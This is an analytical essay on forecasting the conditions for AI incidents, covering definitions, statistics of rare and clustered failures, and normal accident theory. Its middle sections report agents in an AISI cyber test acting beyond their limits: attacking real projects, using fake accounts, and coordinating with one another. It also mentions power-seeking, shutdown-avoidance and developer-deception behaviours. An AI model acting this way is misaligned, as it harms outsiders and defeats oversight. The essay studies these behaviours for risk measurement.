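# Forecasting the conditions under which AI incidents become likely

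## What is a forecast of the conditions for AI incidents?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. Examples include driving software hitting a cyclist and a chatbot encouraging a user who wants to hurt himself. A near miss also counts, such as when a fraudster clones a son's voice and a bank clerk stops the mother just before she sends the money. People can forecast such events in two quite different ways.

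A point prediction specifies the system, the failure and the date, as in "This company's agent will break into that server in July." (An agent is a program in which a language model takes actions by itself, such as running code or opening web pages.) Those involved can check by 1 August whether it came true. A tendency forecast is a claim that a class of incident is likely under a certain condition, without specifying the company, agent or date. An example is "Among agent tests run with live internet access, more than one run in twenty will include an unauthorised action." In a thousand such runs, this forecast is correct if more than 50 include an unauthorised action, regardless of which runs they are. Motor insurers similarly plan around the number of road deaths expected next year without knowing who will die.

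### The parts of a tendency forecast

A complete tendency forecast has six parts: a population (agent test runs), a condition (live internet access), a class of event (an unauthorised action), a rate or comparison (more than one in twenty), a time window and a probability. The sentence about agent tests lacks the last two. A full version might read: "There is a 70% probability that, of the test runs the five largest developers carry out with live internet access in 2027, more than one in twenty will include an unauthorised action." The 70% is how confident the forecaster is that the rate will exceed one in twenty.

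If a forecast leaves out the population, readers don't know what to divide by. Developers design some tests to provoke bad behaviour and others to see whether an agent can book a flight. A rate of one in twenty would be alarming in the flight-booking tests and perhaps unremarkable in the tests meant to provoke. If the forecast leaves out the condition, it gives only a base rate, the frequency of the event across the whole population. A base rate may be accurate, but it gives a developer no reason to think about internet access in particular.

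The class of event is probably the hardest part to specify in practice. For example, a forecaster has to decide whether an agent commits an unauthorised action when it opens a page that nobody told it to open, or only when it logs in somewhere. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), treats risk as a function of both the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. A class that ranges from a stray page view to a stolen customer database leaves the severity unspecified.

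A forecast without a rate amounts to "this will happen sometimes", which one case in a million runs would make true. A comparison can replace the rate, as in "at least twice as often as in runs without internet access", and is easier to defend if the forecaster doesn't know the absolute rate. A forecast without a time window can never fail, because the events could still happen later. A forecast also needs a probability, because a miss should count much more against someone who gave 99% than against someone who gave 55%.

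*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to monitoring. Its template for a question about incidents is "Among S that O, how many R per T?", where S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity that exposes it to harm, R the countable risk event and T the timeframe. In its worked example, S and O are conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, R is a conversation in which the AI system encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, and T is a calendar year. A forecast answers such a question in advance, so it must give a number and the forecaster's confidence in it.

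A precise question can exclude many related incidents. For example, few recorded cases would fully match a question about teenagers who die by suicide with a language model's assistance, but many would match it partially, such as those involving adults, suicide attempts, or suicide plans. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the question may be too narrow.

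### What counts as an incident

As of July 2025, there was no consensus definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Its working definition includes both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Databases and laws define incidents differently, so a forecaster has to choose a definition for the forecast to be meaningful.

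The AI Incident Database is a public archive whose editors work from published reports. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), editors accept an event if someone alleges that it harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment, and if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this test, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down usually doesn't. Editors normally leave out model failures that stay inside testing, and they file general hazards with no event behind them as "issues". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) called the definition "eventy" in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*.

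The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* distinguishes an "AI incident", which involves actual harm, from an "AI hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The monitor, which uses language models to sort news stories, contains both, so a forecast of the monitor's counts needs to specify whether it includes hazards.

The European Union's definition is much narrower. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This excludes near misses. The Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, but within 10 if someone has died and within two for serious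 disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act neither defines a plain "incident" nor requires providers to report one.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text of the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require harm:

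- death or bodily injury that results from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), from tampering with them or from taking them out;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, where "catastrophic" refers to more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident;
- death or bodily injury that results from loss of control of a model.

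The remaining kind requires no harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York has adopted the same definition in its RAISE Act.

A forecast that agents will take unauthorised actions in more than one test run in twenty could be correct and still correspond to zero incidents under all four definitions. An unauthorised action that stays within the test is normally not an incident for the AI Incident Database, though it becomes one if it harms an outsider. The OECD might class it as a hazard. It would almost certainly not count under Article 73, because the reporting duty covers systems already on the market and harms that have already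 happened. Under SB 53, it would count only if it killed or injured someone, did catastrophic damage, or amounted to the kind of deception described above.

Near misses also matter because harm depends on whether somebody stepped in as well as on the hazard. If bank clerks get better at spotting cloned voices, completed frauds fall while the number of attempts stays the same, so a forecast of harm is partly a forecast of how well clerks detect fraud. A forecast that also counts near misses tracks more closely what AI systems and their users are doing. But the count still depends on where the safeguard is. If a robot's own software triggers the emergency stop instead of a worker, the AI Incident Database usually excludes the event, even though the robot misbehaved just as badly.

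Safety engineers commonly assume that near misses outnumber harms. If so, near misses would give forecasters more events to learn from. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting them, whereas mature high-risk fields collect them routinely. When annotators for the AI Incident Database classified an early batch of records, they found 41 incidents that had caused harm, 15 near misses and 44 unclear cases. My guess is that the low number of near misses reflects what journalists report more than what happens.

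### More incidents, a higher rate, and a cause

"AI incidents will increase" can mean that the number of incidents will rise, that the rate will rise, or that some condition is raising the rate. These claims need different evidence, and people easily confuse them.

Even the number of incidents depends on what one counts. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Mengesha and colleagues faced this problem with their self-harm question. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and found two fully matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. But some records describe a single conversation and others a great many. When the team estimated the number of harmful conversations behind the records, they got two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, a rise of at least five-thousandfold.

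Suppose the unit is settled. The count that shows up in the data is still a product of three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × reporting probability

Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could occur, here the number of agent runs. The incident rate is incidents per run, and the reporting probability is the chance that an incident ends up in the data. In a made-up example, there are a million runs in the first year, one in 10,000 goes wrong, and a fifth of the failures get reported, which gives 20 recorded incidents. The next year there are three million runs, one in 20,000 goes wrong, and two fifths of the failures get reported. That gives 60 recorded incidents, three times as many as the year before, even though each run was half as likely to go wrong.

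Aviation shows why the denominator matters. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in air fatalities per passenger mile since 1970. People fly far more now, so the raw number of deaths would badly understate the improvement.

Mengesha and colleagues build their classification on this separation. They call a trend "escalating" when harm per unit of exposure is rising and exposure isn't shrinking, and "mitigating" when exposure is growing but harm per unit isn't. A trend is "concentrating" when exposure is shrinking but harm per unit is steady or rising, and "receding" when neither is getting worse. The raw count can climb under both escalating and mitigating trends, so it can't show which of the two is happening. They call for an urgent response to an escalating trend, possibly including regulation, but only continued monitoring of a mitigating one, since the existing safeguards seem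 to be working. Often nobody can tell which response is needed because, they write, data on deployment and use either does not exist or is not public for most types of AI harm.

Claims about cause need stronger evidence. Suppose agents take three times as many unauthorised actions in runs with live internet access as in runs without it. The access may be responsible, but developers may also give it mainly to their strongest agents on their longest tasks, and those agents might misbehave just as often offline. An experiment could test this by running the same agents on the same tasks and switching access on for a random half. A forecaster doesn't need that experiment to claim that the rate is higher in runs with access, but does need it, or other good evidence of cause, to claim that cutting access would lower the rate.

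### Who can use a forecast that names nobody

Regulators are the obvious users of such a forecast. The Commission describes Article 73 reporting as, among other things, an early warning system that lets authorities identify "potentially harmful patterns". The OECD's *AI Incidents* describes a similar hope, that incident data will document what "risky" AI systems have in common. A regulator with ten inspectors has to decide which kinds of deployment to look at first, and knowing where incidents are concentrated is enough to make that decision.

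This kind of forecast suits insurers even better. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident data. An insurer that covers 400 firms sets its premiums by the expected number and size of claims across all of them. If firms that give their agents live internet access claim more often, the insurer can charge them more without knowing why, as long as the mix of firms stays roughly the same.

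Developers want to know whether their safeguards work and how to prevent incidents from recurring. A tendency forecast is enough to decide how many people to put on call during a round of tests. But whether to remove internet access from the standard test set-up depends on what causes incidents, and a correlation alone could mislead developers. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed people from government safety institutes, civil society, industry and universities, who consistently wanted to know which harms are becoming more frequent or more severe, and which ones matter in a given line of work.

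Forecasts of these conditions don't help with a decision about a single case. An engineer deciding whether to switch off a particular agent needs evidence about that agent, and a court deciding who pays for a particular injury needs evidence about that injury.

### Two doubts

These forecasts are hard to test because no single event refutes them. After a year with few recorded incidents, the forecaster can argue that the condition never held or that incidents went unrecorded, and a vaguely worded forecast can fit almost any outcome. Writing down all six parts beforehand rules out some of these excuses, but testing the forecast also requires data. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on critical safety incidents with anonymised, aggregated information. That report could settle a forecast about how many incidents the office reviewed. It would be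 little use for a forecast about rates, because the law does not require any measure of exposure.

The other doubt is whether anyone could have good grounds for such a forecast when the technology changes so fast. The evidence for a rate comes from past runs, and the agents developers test in 2027 will differ from those that produced the 2026 data. The rules also change. Article 73 carried a start date of 2 August 2026, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's note on the July 2026 amendments, explains that duties the amendments do not address keep their dates. But according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Reports of serious incidents might therefore rise sharply around those dates even if no AI system has become more dangerous.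 A forecaster who starts from last year's rate needs a reason to think it still applies, and the fact that it held last year is a weak reason if developers have since replaced most of the systems behind it.

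## How can the rate of incidents be predictable when single failures are not?

Nobody can tell in advance whether a particular agent run will go wrong. But if last year's incident rate still applies, the number of failures in a thousand runs is easier to forecast, because lucky and unlucky outcomes partly cancel out. How well they cancel depends mostly on whether the runs fail independently.

### Adding up small chances

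Let p be the chance that one run contains an incident and n the number of runs. Runs are independent if the outcome of one doesn't change the chances in any other. Each run then passes without an incident with probability 1 − p, and all n do so with probability (1 − p)^n. This gives

chance of at least one incident = 1 − (1 − p)^n

expected number of incidents = np

People easily confuse the expected number of harmful outputs with the chance of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number is one a day. A footnote approximates the chance of at least one as np, the number of queries times the chance per query, which would make a harmful output certain every day. The exact chance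 is about 63%, so more than a third of days would pass without one, while some would have two or three. The approximation works only when np is far below one.

To get the chance of exactly k incidents, write λ for the expected number np. If n is large and p small, the answer is close to the Poisson distribution:

chance of exactly k incidents = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

The case k = 0 shows where the exponential comes from, since (1 − λ/n)^n approaches e^(−λ) as n grows. With λ = 4, the chance of no incidents is 1.8%, the chance of exactly four is 19.5%, and the chance of ten or more is 0.8%.

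The runs don't need to have the same p. If the chances are p₁, p₂ and so on, λ is their sum, and the total is still nearly Poisson as long as each chance is small. The Poisson formula in effect allows a single run to count as two or more incidents, when it can really produce at most one, but this hardly matters for a rare event. The statistician Lucien Le Cam proved that the error is at most the sum of the squared chances. For 1,000 independent deployments with a 0.4% chance each, that is at most 1.6 percentage points on the probability of any statement about the total. A forecaster therefore needs a good estimate of the summed chances, but doesn't need to know how much each deployment contributes.

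The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, λ, so its standard deviation is √λ. If λ is 4, the standard deviation is 2, or half the mean. If λ is 10,000, it is 100, or 1% of the mean. A rate can therefore be predictable even when single failures aren't. But this relative spread shrinks around the true λ, and the forecaster's estimate of λ improves only with more evidence, not with more runs next year.

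### A worked example: 122 test runs

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran an evaluation in which agents based on seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents live internet access and switched off the developers' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of the 122 runs described in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, such as trying to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. The attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

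Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, though with so small a sample the underlying rate could easily be higher or lower. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range around a proportion, is about 4.5% to 14.4%. A forecast of "more than one run in twenty" would have been right about these 122 runs, but the interval extends just below 5%, so the test doesn't quite establish that the underlying rate is above one in twenty.

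At a rate of 8.2%, about four of fifty similar runs would include an unsanctioned action on average, and the chance of at least one such run would be 1 − 0.918^50, or about 98.6%. At the low end of the interval, the expected number is 2.3 and the chance of at least one is about 90%. At the high end, the expected number is 7.2 and the chance is over 99.9%. So a forecaster could be fairly confident that at least one of the fifty runs would include an unsanctioned action but have little idea how many would.

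The numbers depend on counting runs. AISI catalogued 19 actions in the 10 runs but warned that these were not separate incidents, since most came from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs gives 15.6%, which is not the probability of any particular event. The AI Incident Database records the whole episode as one entry, *Incident 1633*.

The 8.2% rate can't be used to estimate incidents in ordinary deployment. AISI notes that the models in these configurations aren't commercially available, and that it can't yet say how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. The agents were trying to break into something, which most users don't ask for. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made it look as if no permitted solution existed, and AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules.

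### From a small test to deployment

AISI's agents misbehaved often enough that the failures could be counted. Many failures are too rare for that, but *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that events never seen in development are likely to become prominent in deployment, because people use the models so much. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts has about a 99% chance of including no such prompt. Ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred.

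*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) drew a related contrast. A model's average error on its training task falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but specific abilities can appear abruptly, and nobody can anticipate every input or output. The paper was about what larger models would be able to do, while later work studied the narrower question of how often a given model will fail.

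Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each test query by measuring how close it comes to causing a failure. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. The share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour is the query's "elicitation probability". For n queries in deployment, the chance of at least one failure is then the earlier formula with unequal chances:

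1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk tends to come from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the highest ones in deployment will probably exceed anything in the test. Jones and colleagues estimate them with extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of only three types of distribution, and the method assumes the type called Gumbel. It has four steps:

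1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as the query gets closer to reliable failure.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test and estimate, for each, the fraction S of all queries that would score higher.
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
4. Extend the line. One query in n exceeds the score at which S = 1/n, so that score is Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability of e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

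(Jones and colleagues print the last formula with a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from their equation for the line.)

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the worst query's −log p by the same factor. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−9 and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−6. Using base-10 logs, −log p falls from 9 to 6, which is two thirds of its earlier value. If the pattern continues, it falls to 4 for the worst query in 10,000 and to about 2.7 for the worst in 100,000. That last query would produce the harmful output about once in 460 attempts, even though no query in the test did so more than about once in a million.

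To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The Gumbel forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler baseline, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The Gumbel forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The Gumbel method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

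Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure across up to 500,000 queries, made from 1,000 test queries, were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses paraphrases. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that marked useful instructions. Their forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

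They also tried the method on misaligned actions, such as choosing to gain power or avoid shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Here the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) varied, and the forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the baseline. A developer would need a forecast for the questions where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the likelier one, and on those the gap narrowed to 0.14 against 0.18.

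All of these deployments were simulated, with queries from the same source as the test. Real users may ask different things, and attackers adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. One possible reason is that the line bends upwards beyond the test data. Another is that deployment may contain a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. If a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no way of drawing the line will correct the forecast.

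To address this, they fine-tuned the model so that the straight line would predict its worst failures, and penalised forecast errors only where the correction also lowered the risk. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, the squared forecast error on new prompts fell by a factor of about 60. That is promising for developers who control the training, but it doesn't help an outsider who has to forecast the behaviour of a finished model.

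Other researchers in 2026 tried to measure rare failures directly instead of extrapolating to them. Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, which fails far more often, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. Their estimates matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the unsafe version by sampling more from unfinished answers that look likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers failures with probabilities as low as one in a billion, which are too rare for plain sampling to measure practically.

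Angell and colleagues also show that a single try can mislead. They put 313 harmful queries to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave only its most likely response, but 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Innocent rewordings of a query could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a developer who measures one phrasing precisely may still know little about how the model will respond when thousands of people phrase the request in their own way.

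### When failures come together

The Poisson model assumes that runs are independent. If each run has the same chance p of an incident, the expected number of incidents in n runs is np, however strongly the runs depend on one another. But dependence can make incidents cluster. Suppose fifty runs each have an 8.2% chance of going wrong, but either all of them go wrong or none does. The chance of at least one incident is then 8.2%, instead of the 98.6% it would be if the runs were independent, but any failure means that all fifty runs fail. This kind of dependence makes a test more likely to produce either no incidents or very many.

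Copies of one model can be expected to fail together because they share the same weights and often the same instructions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI gave flawed instructions to 10 runs of Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, and that in 7 of them the agent tried to attack a route the instructions prohibited. (These are not the ten runs that acted on the live internet.) Four Mythos 5 runs independently arrived at the same unsanctioned technique, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic later replayed the most serious run from one point in its transcript. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, against 0–13% for three other models. Whatever brings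 one copy to that point will probably bring others there too, and most of them will then begin the same attack.

This also makes the interval around the 8.2% less reliable, because it was calculated as if the 122 runs were independent. If dependence meant that they carried only as much information as 61 independent runs, the interval would widen to about 3.6% to 17.8%.

Statisticians call a count overdispersed when its variance exceeds its mean. This happens, for example, when the rate itself varies from year to year, because the variance of the count is then the average rate plus the variance of the rate. Take two made-up fleets of agents that each average four incidents a year. The steady fleet has the same rate every year. The other fleet's rate is usually one incident a year, but in one year out of ten, on average, a flawed update to the shared model raises it to 31.

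| | Steady fleet | Fleet with occasional flawed updates |
|---|---|---|
| Average incidents per year | 4 | 4 |
| Variance | 4 | 85 |
| Chance of a year with no incidents | 1.8% | 33% |
| Chance of a year with ten or more | 0.8% | 10% |

An insurer with enough money for nine incidents a year would run short about once in 120 years with the steady fleet, but about once in ten years with the fleet that receives flawed updates. The insurer may not be able to see this risk in past data. There is a 73% chance that three years will pass without a flawed update, and an estimate based on those years would be about one incident a year, a quarter of the true average. As a steady fleet grows, the scatter shrinks relative to the mean, but with flawed updates it stays above twice the mean however many agents share the model.

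Agents can also influence each other directly. AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and that later agents found and used them. Suppose each incident triggers r further incidents on average, with r below one. Each original incident then leads to an average total of 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) incidents, including itself. At r = 0.5 the total doubles, and at r = 0.8 it is five times as large. If r reaches one, the chain can keep growing until someone stops it. When agents influence each other this way, even the expected number of incidents is wrong if the forecaster estimated p from agents running alone.

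Differences between models cause a milder problem. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs in the AISI test, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, or 3%, and the other five models in none of their 44 runs combined. The 8.2% is an average over AISI's particular mix of models. Fifty runs of Mythos 5 alone would contain about ten affected runs on average, and fifty of GPT-5.6 Sol between one and two, although that second estimate rests on a single affected run. The other five models' 44 clean runs are compatible with a true combined rate of up to about 7%. A forecaster who knows which models will run can add up their chances, and the number of affected runs will still be close to Poisson if those chances are small. If the forecaster doesn't know the mix, the rate varies with it, which makes the count overdispersed.

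Rates also change when developers replace their models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports an Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for its predecessor. Someone who applied the old rate to 50 runs of the new model would expect about 40 such runs but see about 15, a difference too large to be explained by Poisson scatter.

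### When a few events do most of the harm

Even a perfect forecast of the number of incidents can be a poor guide to the harm they cause. Suppose there are 100 independent incidents a year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing $10 billion and otherwise costs $10,000. In about 99% of years the total is $1 million, but the expected total is about $101 million a year, because the rare event contributes $100 million of it. Someone who averaged the costs over twenty years would most likely underestimate the expected annual total by a factor of about 100.

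Statisticians describe such losses as heavy-tailed. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α). In the long run, the largest 1% of losses make up about 5% of the total when α = 3 and about two thirds when α = 1.1. When α is 2 or below, the variance is infinite, so sample averages converge very slowly. When α is 1 or below, the mean is infinite too.

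The heaviness of the tail for AI incidents is hard to judge from the records, partly because the worst events may not have happened yet, and partly because one entry in an incident database can stand for a single conversation and another for thousands. Shared models make the problem worse, because a flaw that would cause a small loss in one deployment can cause a very large one if it affects every customer on the same day. An insurer that caps its payout for each incident, and for all the incidents that stem from one flaw, can still make good use of a forecast of the number of incidents. A government that has to deal with the remaining damage also needs a forecast of how severe the incidents will be.

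## Which conditions are said to make AI incidents likely, and why?

The calculations so far took the incident rate from past runs. Past runs predict incidents poorly when conditions change, so a forecaster needs some theory of why accidents happen. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed one after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published it in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. Several researchers have since applied it to AI.

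### Normal accident theory

In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. There can be faults in the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or environment. Engineers therefore add alarms, buffers and backups, which deal with most single failures. But occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way nobody anticipated and defeat these safeguards.

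Four things failed at Three Mile Island. Three of them had failed before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four separately. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made the situation worse, and over half the core melted. The rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours in hadn't worked out what was happening.

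Designers miss such combinations of failures partly because there are so many. A system with 100 parts has 100 possible single failures, but 4,950 possible pairs of failures and about 3.9 million possible sets of four. Most are harmless, but no team can check them all.

Perrow uses two variables to identify the systems at risk, and the first is how complex their interactions are. In a system with complex interactions, parts sit close together, share connections and feed back into one another, and operators have to infer what is happening from indirect information. One example is a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, a fault in the middle doesn't interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end.

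The other variable is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, steps must follow in a fixed order and without delay, there is only one way to reach the goal, and the only buffers are those the designers put in. A loosely coupled system has slack, so people can pause, reorder the work or improvise a substitute. The two variables give four classes:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
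| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing, post offices | Universities, military expeditions |

If a dam fails, engineers can understand why, but they can't stop the failure from spreading. Universities are full of unexpected interactions, but if a teacher falls ill, a colleague can take over the lesson. Only systems in the top right class have failures that interact in ways operators don't understand and spread before operators can work out what is happening. Perrow calls the result a "system accident" or "normal accident".

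Perrow gave two reasons why better operators can't remove the risk. First, tight coupling and complex interactions require opposite kinds of control. Tight coupling requires central control, because only the people at the top can see the whole system and there is no time for debate. Complex interactions require local control, because only the people close to a small failure can make sense of it. Perrow thought it difficult and perhaps impossible for an organisation to have both. Second, safeguards are themselves parts that can fail. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. He concluded that society should abandon, scale back or redesign such systems if an accident could kill hundreds of people at once.

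### What the theory predicts and leaves open

Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, and he stresses that they may be rare. An event with a constant 1 in 10,000 chance per year will almost certainly happen eventually, but it has only about a 1% chance of happening within a century. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites an objection that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes", since the wait may be longer than the system's working life.

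The theory supplies four of the six parts of a tendency forecast: a population (technological systems), a condition (complex interactions with tight coupling), a class of event (system accidents) and a comparison (more such accidents than in other systems with similar exposure). It gives no time window or probability, and it does not quantify the comparison.

The theory also covers only a small share of accidents. Perrow writes that accidents in which a component simply fails are preventable and vastly more common. He excludes the *Challenger* space shuttle, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the gas leak at Bhopal in India from his theory because designers, managers or workers made large, avoidable mistakes in each. He attributes preventable accidents to pressure to produce, investigators with an interest in blaming the operator, and costs that fall on the public instead of the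 firm.

The theory also doesn't predict how much harm an accident does. Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, yet hundreds of chemical plants with similar potential had run for decades. The US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad, but the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses kept the death toll down. A forecaster could have predicted all 17 releases correctly and still been wrong to expect a death toll like Bhopal's.

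### How the conditions could cause AI incidents

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that AI systems meet Perrow's criteria for normal accidents and that their operators' incentives make accidents more likely. Williams and Yampolskiy turned the theory into a checklist that a developer can fill in before anything fails. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, added that AI is easy to obtain and usually incomplete. The conditions named in these works overlap, but they lead to incidents in quite different ways.

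Opacity makes errors harder to catch. Bianchi and colleagues give the example of machine translation, which used to run in separate steps with a check at each one. A single neural network now does the whole job, so a mistake can pass from input to output unchecked. Maas adds a slower effect. If operators can't recognise near misses in an opaque system, they can't learn from them, and they may not recognise any warning before an accident.

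Speed and tight coupling leave people less time to step in. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, a timely rescue depends on the delay between the AI's output and its effect, how visible the problem is, how often someone is looking, and whether that person can fix it. If each of these four conditions were met 90% of the time, independently of the others, a rescue would succeed about 66% of the time. In automated stock trading, the delay is too short for a rescue, since the market can go from normal to disastrous before anyone notices. By contrast, Maas points out that a biased algorithm used in criminal sentencing feeds into a slow human process, which gives people some chance to spot its errors. Speed also creates more chances for an incident because, as Bianchi and colleagues note, a faster model with the same error rate makes more errors per hour.

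Wide integration lets an error in one system affect others. A voice assistant that mishears a child is a nuisance, but if it is connected to a shop and a credit card, it can order toys, which Bianchi and colleagues report has happened. Easy availability mainly raises exposure, because anyone with basic programming skills can build an application. It may also raise the rate, since many of those people have no experience of running risky technology. Incompleteness then matters more, because a model that works on the data its developers tested may fail in a setting they never considered.

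Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect more autonomous assistants to cause more accidents through badly specified or misread instructions. When a user states a goal and the assistant chooses the actions, each additional action is another chance to do something the user would have forbidden. Automation also erodes the skills people need to intervene when a system fails. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of a driver who must take over from a failing self-driving system after months of hardly driving.

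Competing objectives and race pressure affect incidents by changing how people behave. Maas expects competitors to deploy systems with less testing, even when they are nominally committed to safety. Maas also argues that an engineer under a tight deadline may find it inconvenient to report an anomaly that looks insignificant. Firms may also keep quiet about security incidents because the details could help a rival. Race pressure could therefore raise the incident rate while making each incident less likely to be reported, so the recorded count might not change.

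*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen without anyone deciding to take a risk. Before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers repeatedly saw erosion in the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets. Each flight that survived made the erosion seem more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe. The paper argues that each model release without a catastrophe likewise makes the next release seem more acceptable. It also names two conditions that the AI papers above discuss less: warnings that never reach the people who could act on them, and outside overseers who come to depend on the firms they oversee.

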